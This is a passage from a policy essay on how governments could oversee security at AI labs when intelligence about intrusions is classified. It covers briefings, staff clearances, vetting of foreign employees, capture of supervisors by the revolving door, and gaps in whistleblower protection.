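Warnings can also be too technical for the person who has to act on them. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, much of which companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that executives could use. A list of suspicious internet addresses would not help a chief executive decide whether to stop releases for two weeks.

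The remaining option is a one-time briefing. Officials could invite the chief executive to a government building, have him sign a non-disclosure agreement, and tell him only about the intrusion. He could then approve the rebuild, but like the head of security, he could not explain it to the directors and engineers. Officials could reduce this problem by setting a date for lowering the classification, as Hersman recommends for intelligence shared with labs. The engineers might then learn after six months why they had lost two weeks, and be more willing to trust the next unexplained order.

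### Clearances at the labs

Some labs already have cleared staff, though the number is not public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that cleared engineers will help the government use the company's models in classified systems, and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. OpenAI's advertisement for a personnel security specialist mentions a "high-volume operational queue", which suggests more than a handful of cases. But these employees have clearances to support classified government work, so a lab that employs them may still have no cleared person responsible for the build system of its commercial models.

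Labs have also hired former intelligence officials. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. These people know how spies work and whom to call in Washington. However, a former CIA officer loses access to current intelligence on leaving, so hiring one doesn't give a lab someone who can read a classified report on its build system.

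Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could clear lab employees in sensitive roles even if they don't work on a federal contract. The lab would also need access to a secure facility for reading and discussing classified material, and some newer labs may not have that access.

DCSA, the agency that handles most of these investigations, already had a large backlog in 2025 and has since turned to AI for help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who says the agency is trying to use AI "to make these little tiny decisions" before passing them to a human. If this works as well as the agency claims, delay will become a smaller obstacle, but citizenship will still be one.

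### Staff from abroad

Clearances are normally open only to American citizens, and AI labs depend heavily on people from other countries. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a CSET estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Many will have become citizens, and some were citizens all along, so the share who can't get a clearance is lower, but labs don't publish it.

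Even a moderate share of foreign nationals makes it hard to form a team made up only of citizens. Suppose 40 percent of a lab's engineers are foreign nationals, and the lab picks five engineers for the rebuild on skill alone. The chance that all five are citizens is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. The head of security could choose only citizens, but she might have to leave out the engineer who designed the system, and colleagues would wonder why.

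The government's June 2026 export-control directive to Anthropic showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. It barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from the two models without a licence. The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that officials had earlier considered keeping foreign staff at all American labs away from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

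Just Security argues for vetting employees in proportion to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who can move a model's weights would face checks similar to those for a security clearance. Defence and semiconductor companies have long managed foreign staff in broadly this way.

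Government help would make these checks more useful. A lab can't search intelligence records, and if it hires an investigator in California, state law may entitle the applicant to a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate that this possibility deters companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want a suspected spy to read the assessment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with personnel vetting. Agencies could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation.

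Mitch and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the lab submits names and gets back a pass or fail for each. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who were seeking access. But databases contain mistakes, and an engineer who fails because of a mistake can't correct it without being told the reason. These checks look for spies and terrorists, so they may miss an employee who is careless or needs money.

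Labs have good reason to want some form of vetting. Constantin reports that Anthropic, before its stock market listing in November 2026, told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that governments or competitors might pressure its staff.

A lab can use vetting to decide whom to trust, but vetting doesn't let a foreign engineer read classified intelligence. If she designed the lab's build system, she can still help rebuild it from unclassified instructions, but she won't know what she is looking for.

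### Two masters

A lab's head of security depends on the lab for her salary and on the government for her clearance, and either can end her career. The chief executive may dismiss her on a pretext if she tells officials that the lab is hiding a fault. Officials may question her clearance if she annoys them, and under *Egan* she would have little recourse in court.

Employees who hold shares in their company have more to lose by speaking out. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A security chief whose complaint was classified could not count on the same help from the press.

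Agency officials have a similar problem, because the labs they supervise may be their best future employers. The testing centre CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Full supervision teams at six labs would need 90 people, and dividing that budget among them gives about $111,000 each. OpenAI offers its personnel security specialist between $126,000 and $175,000, plus equity, and engineers who understand frontier models can expect far more.

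The centre has also lost staff, and it has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices, so the centre's staff may have to consider what the White House wants as well as what the labs might offer them.

### Do supervisors go easy on future employers?

The Australian survey linked cooperative enforcement to inspectors who came from the industry. Those inspectors may sympathize with old colleagues, or they may just know the business well enough to settle problems by talking. A supervisor's next job may also influence her more than her last one.

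Economists have found evidence of leniency in some agencies and not in others. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On the whole, the hope of a private job seemed to make these lawyers tougher, probably because a strong record in court attracts employers, but those based in Washington showed some sign of leniency.

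Bank supervision is a closer comparison. Federal and state examiners take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and the study found no support for the idea that they were lenient to get jobs at banks.

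The less favorable part of this evidence could easily apply to labs. When an SEC lawyer wins in open court, every law firm can see how good she is. When an official supervising a lab finds a serious fault, the finding is kept secret, and hardly anyone outside her agency knows of it except the lab she has embarrassed. That lab may still be impressed and want to hire her, but she can't count on it. Secrecy therefore weakens ambitious officials' main reason to be tough.

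INPO's inspectors gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade despite industry ties. But most of the industry inspectors already had jobs at other utilities and did not need one from the plant they were grading.

### Rotation, waiting periods and second opinions

Moving supervisors between labs makes it harder for a lab's staff to befriend them, but the supervisors lose knowledge of the lab's systems each time, so replacing everyone at once would be a mistake. If a team of 15 replaced five members a year, each person would stay for three years, and ten people would always know the lab from the year before. Rotation does less to stop supervisors from favoring labs that might later hire them, since a supervisor who moves among six labs could hope for a job at any of them.

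Federal ethics rules already bar officials from working on matters that affect a company while they are negotiating a job there, but an official can hope for a job long before negotiating one. A waiting period addresses this more directly. An official might agree not to work for a lab for a year after supervising it. But a year is a long time in AI, and good engineers may refuse to join an agency if they fear falling behind. Limiting the ban to the labs a person has supervised would leave her free to join others, and paying her during the wait would also help.

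The agency could also borrow staff. Hersman suggests short government assignments and a reserve of experts vetted in advance, and the White House memorandum calls for such a reserve. Borrowed experts bring current knowledge, but anyone who works for a lab should never see a competitor's file.

Assigning two reviewers to each important decision would make leniency less likely. If each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly closing a finding, and they judge independently, both will do so 4 percent of the time. But if both hope to join the same lab, the chance that both wrongly close it could be close to 20 percent. An engineer from CAISI and a security specialist from an intelligence agency would make a better pair than two engineers from CAISI, because they probably have different careers in mind.

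Written dissent may be the most useful of these measures, and it takes little effort. An examiner who wanted an urgent finding but was overruled could write a page explaining why it was needed, and the manager could add a reply. The cleared overseer would read these pages first. Some officials would write mainly to protect themselves, as bank regulators seem to have done once their orders became public. But the notes would show who knew about the fault and when, and no manager could remove them without leaving a gap in the record.

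### Reporting a concealed failure

If the managers and the agency both ignore a fault, an employee may have to report it to someone above them. The engineers who reported Peach Bottom's sleeping operators to the regulator had no classified information to protect, and the regulator had the power to act.

Anyone who wants to report classified information must take it to a person who may lawfully receive it, usually an agency's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Under the law for intelligence whistleblowers, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency takes an urgent complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general judges whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then forwards it to the committees. The whistleblower can also approach the committees directly after telling the inspector general and following instructions for protecting the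 secrets. The standard non-disclosure agreement preserves these rights.

That law concerns intelligence activities, so it is poorly suited to a report about the build system. The head of security could use it more easily to report that an intelligence agency had known about the spies for months and warned nobody. A complaint that the lab broke a promise to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, would probably not qualify.

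The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants who expose illegality, waste or corruption, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It should therefore cover a CAISI official who reports that a manager buried a finding. Other laws protect federal contractors' employees when they report certain wrongdoing, mostly connected with a government contract. Federal law also forbids officials to revoke a security clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure. Someone who loses a clearance this way must generally complain to an inspector general instead of suing, and may wait a long time without access or work.

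### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has violated the act.

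A missing second approval may not meet the first test, because the catastrophe would be several steps away. It is more likely to meet the second, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. Skipping the approval could break state law if the lab's framework promised it, but probably would not if the lab promised it only in a private agreement with federal officials.

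Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. Breaking a voluntary security commitment is often legal, so employees who report it may not be protected. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

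The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or security vulnerabilities. Legal 500 describes these vulnerabilities as lapses that could lead to the theft of AI technology or its acquisition by foreign entities. The missing second approval fits that description almost exactly, whether or not it breaks a law.

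Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November and will expire with the current Congress in January. It has support from both parties, so the new Democratic majorities could take it up again. Congress might also weaken California's protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the package's authors.

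Neither law would let an employee publish classified facts, because both deal with how an employer treats its staff, not with who may see the government's secrets. A state could not authorise access to those secrets anyway. An employee could lawfully report the missing approval step to California's attorney general, but not the intelligence about the spies.

The head of security can often avoid this problem by reporting the two facts separately. She could use the lab's own audit to tell the attorney general that the control is missing, and report the intrusion to an inspector general. The first report would have to avoid hinting at the intrusion. A cleared lawyer could check it, but few lawyers have clearances.

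### Who falls between the schemes

The table assumes that the federal bill has not passed.

| Person | What the law offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk manager at a California lab | Protection under SB 53 | Broken promises that are neither illegal nor clearly catastrophic |
| Engineer whose job does not involve safety risks | General laws for people who report illegal acts | SB 53 may not apply |
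| Outside evaluator inside a lab | Whatever the contract says | SB 53 covers employees |
| Cleared lab employee with no federal contract | An inspector general may listen | Contractor protections may not apply |
| Executive after a one-time briefing | The same lawful recipients | No clear protection at work |
| CAISI official | Civil service protection | No right to tell the public classified facts |
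| Foreign engineer on a work visa | The same job protection as citizens | Losing the job may mean leaving the country |

Even people whom the law covers may find retaliation hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. In October, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", as quoted in Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in such disputes, and classified evidence would make it harder still.

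Labs and officials could close several of these gaps without waiting for Congress. A supervision agreement could allow any employee, contractor or evaluator to report a security fault to the cleared overseer, provided the law lets the overseer receive any classified material in the report. Labs could then promise in their employment and service contracts not to punish anyone for making such a report, and staff could enforce that promise in court. The promise should explicitly cover reports of broken voluntary commitments. An engineer who noticed that the build system still accepted changes without a second approval could then report it without first working out whether the lab had broken a law.
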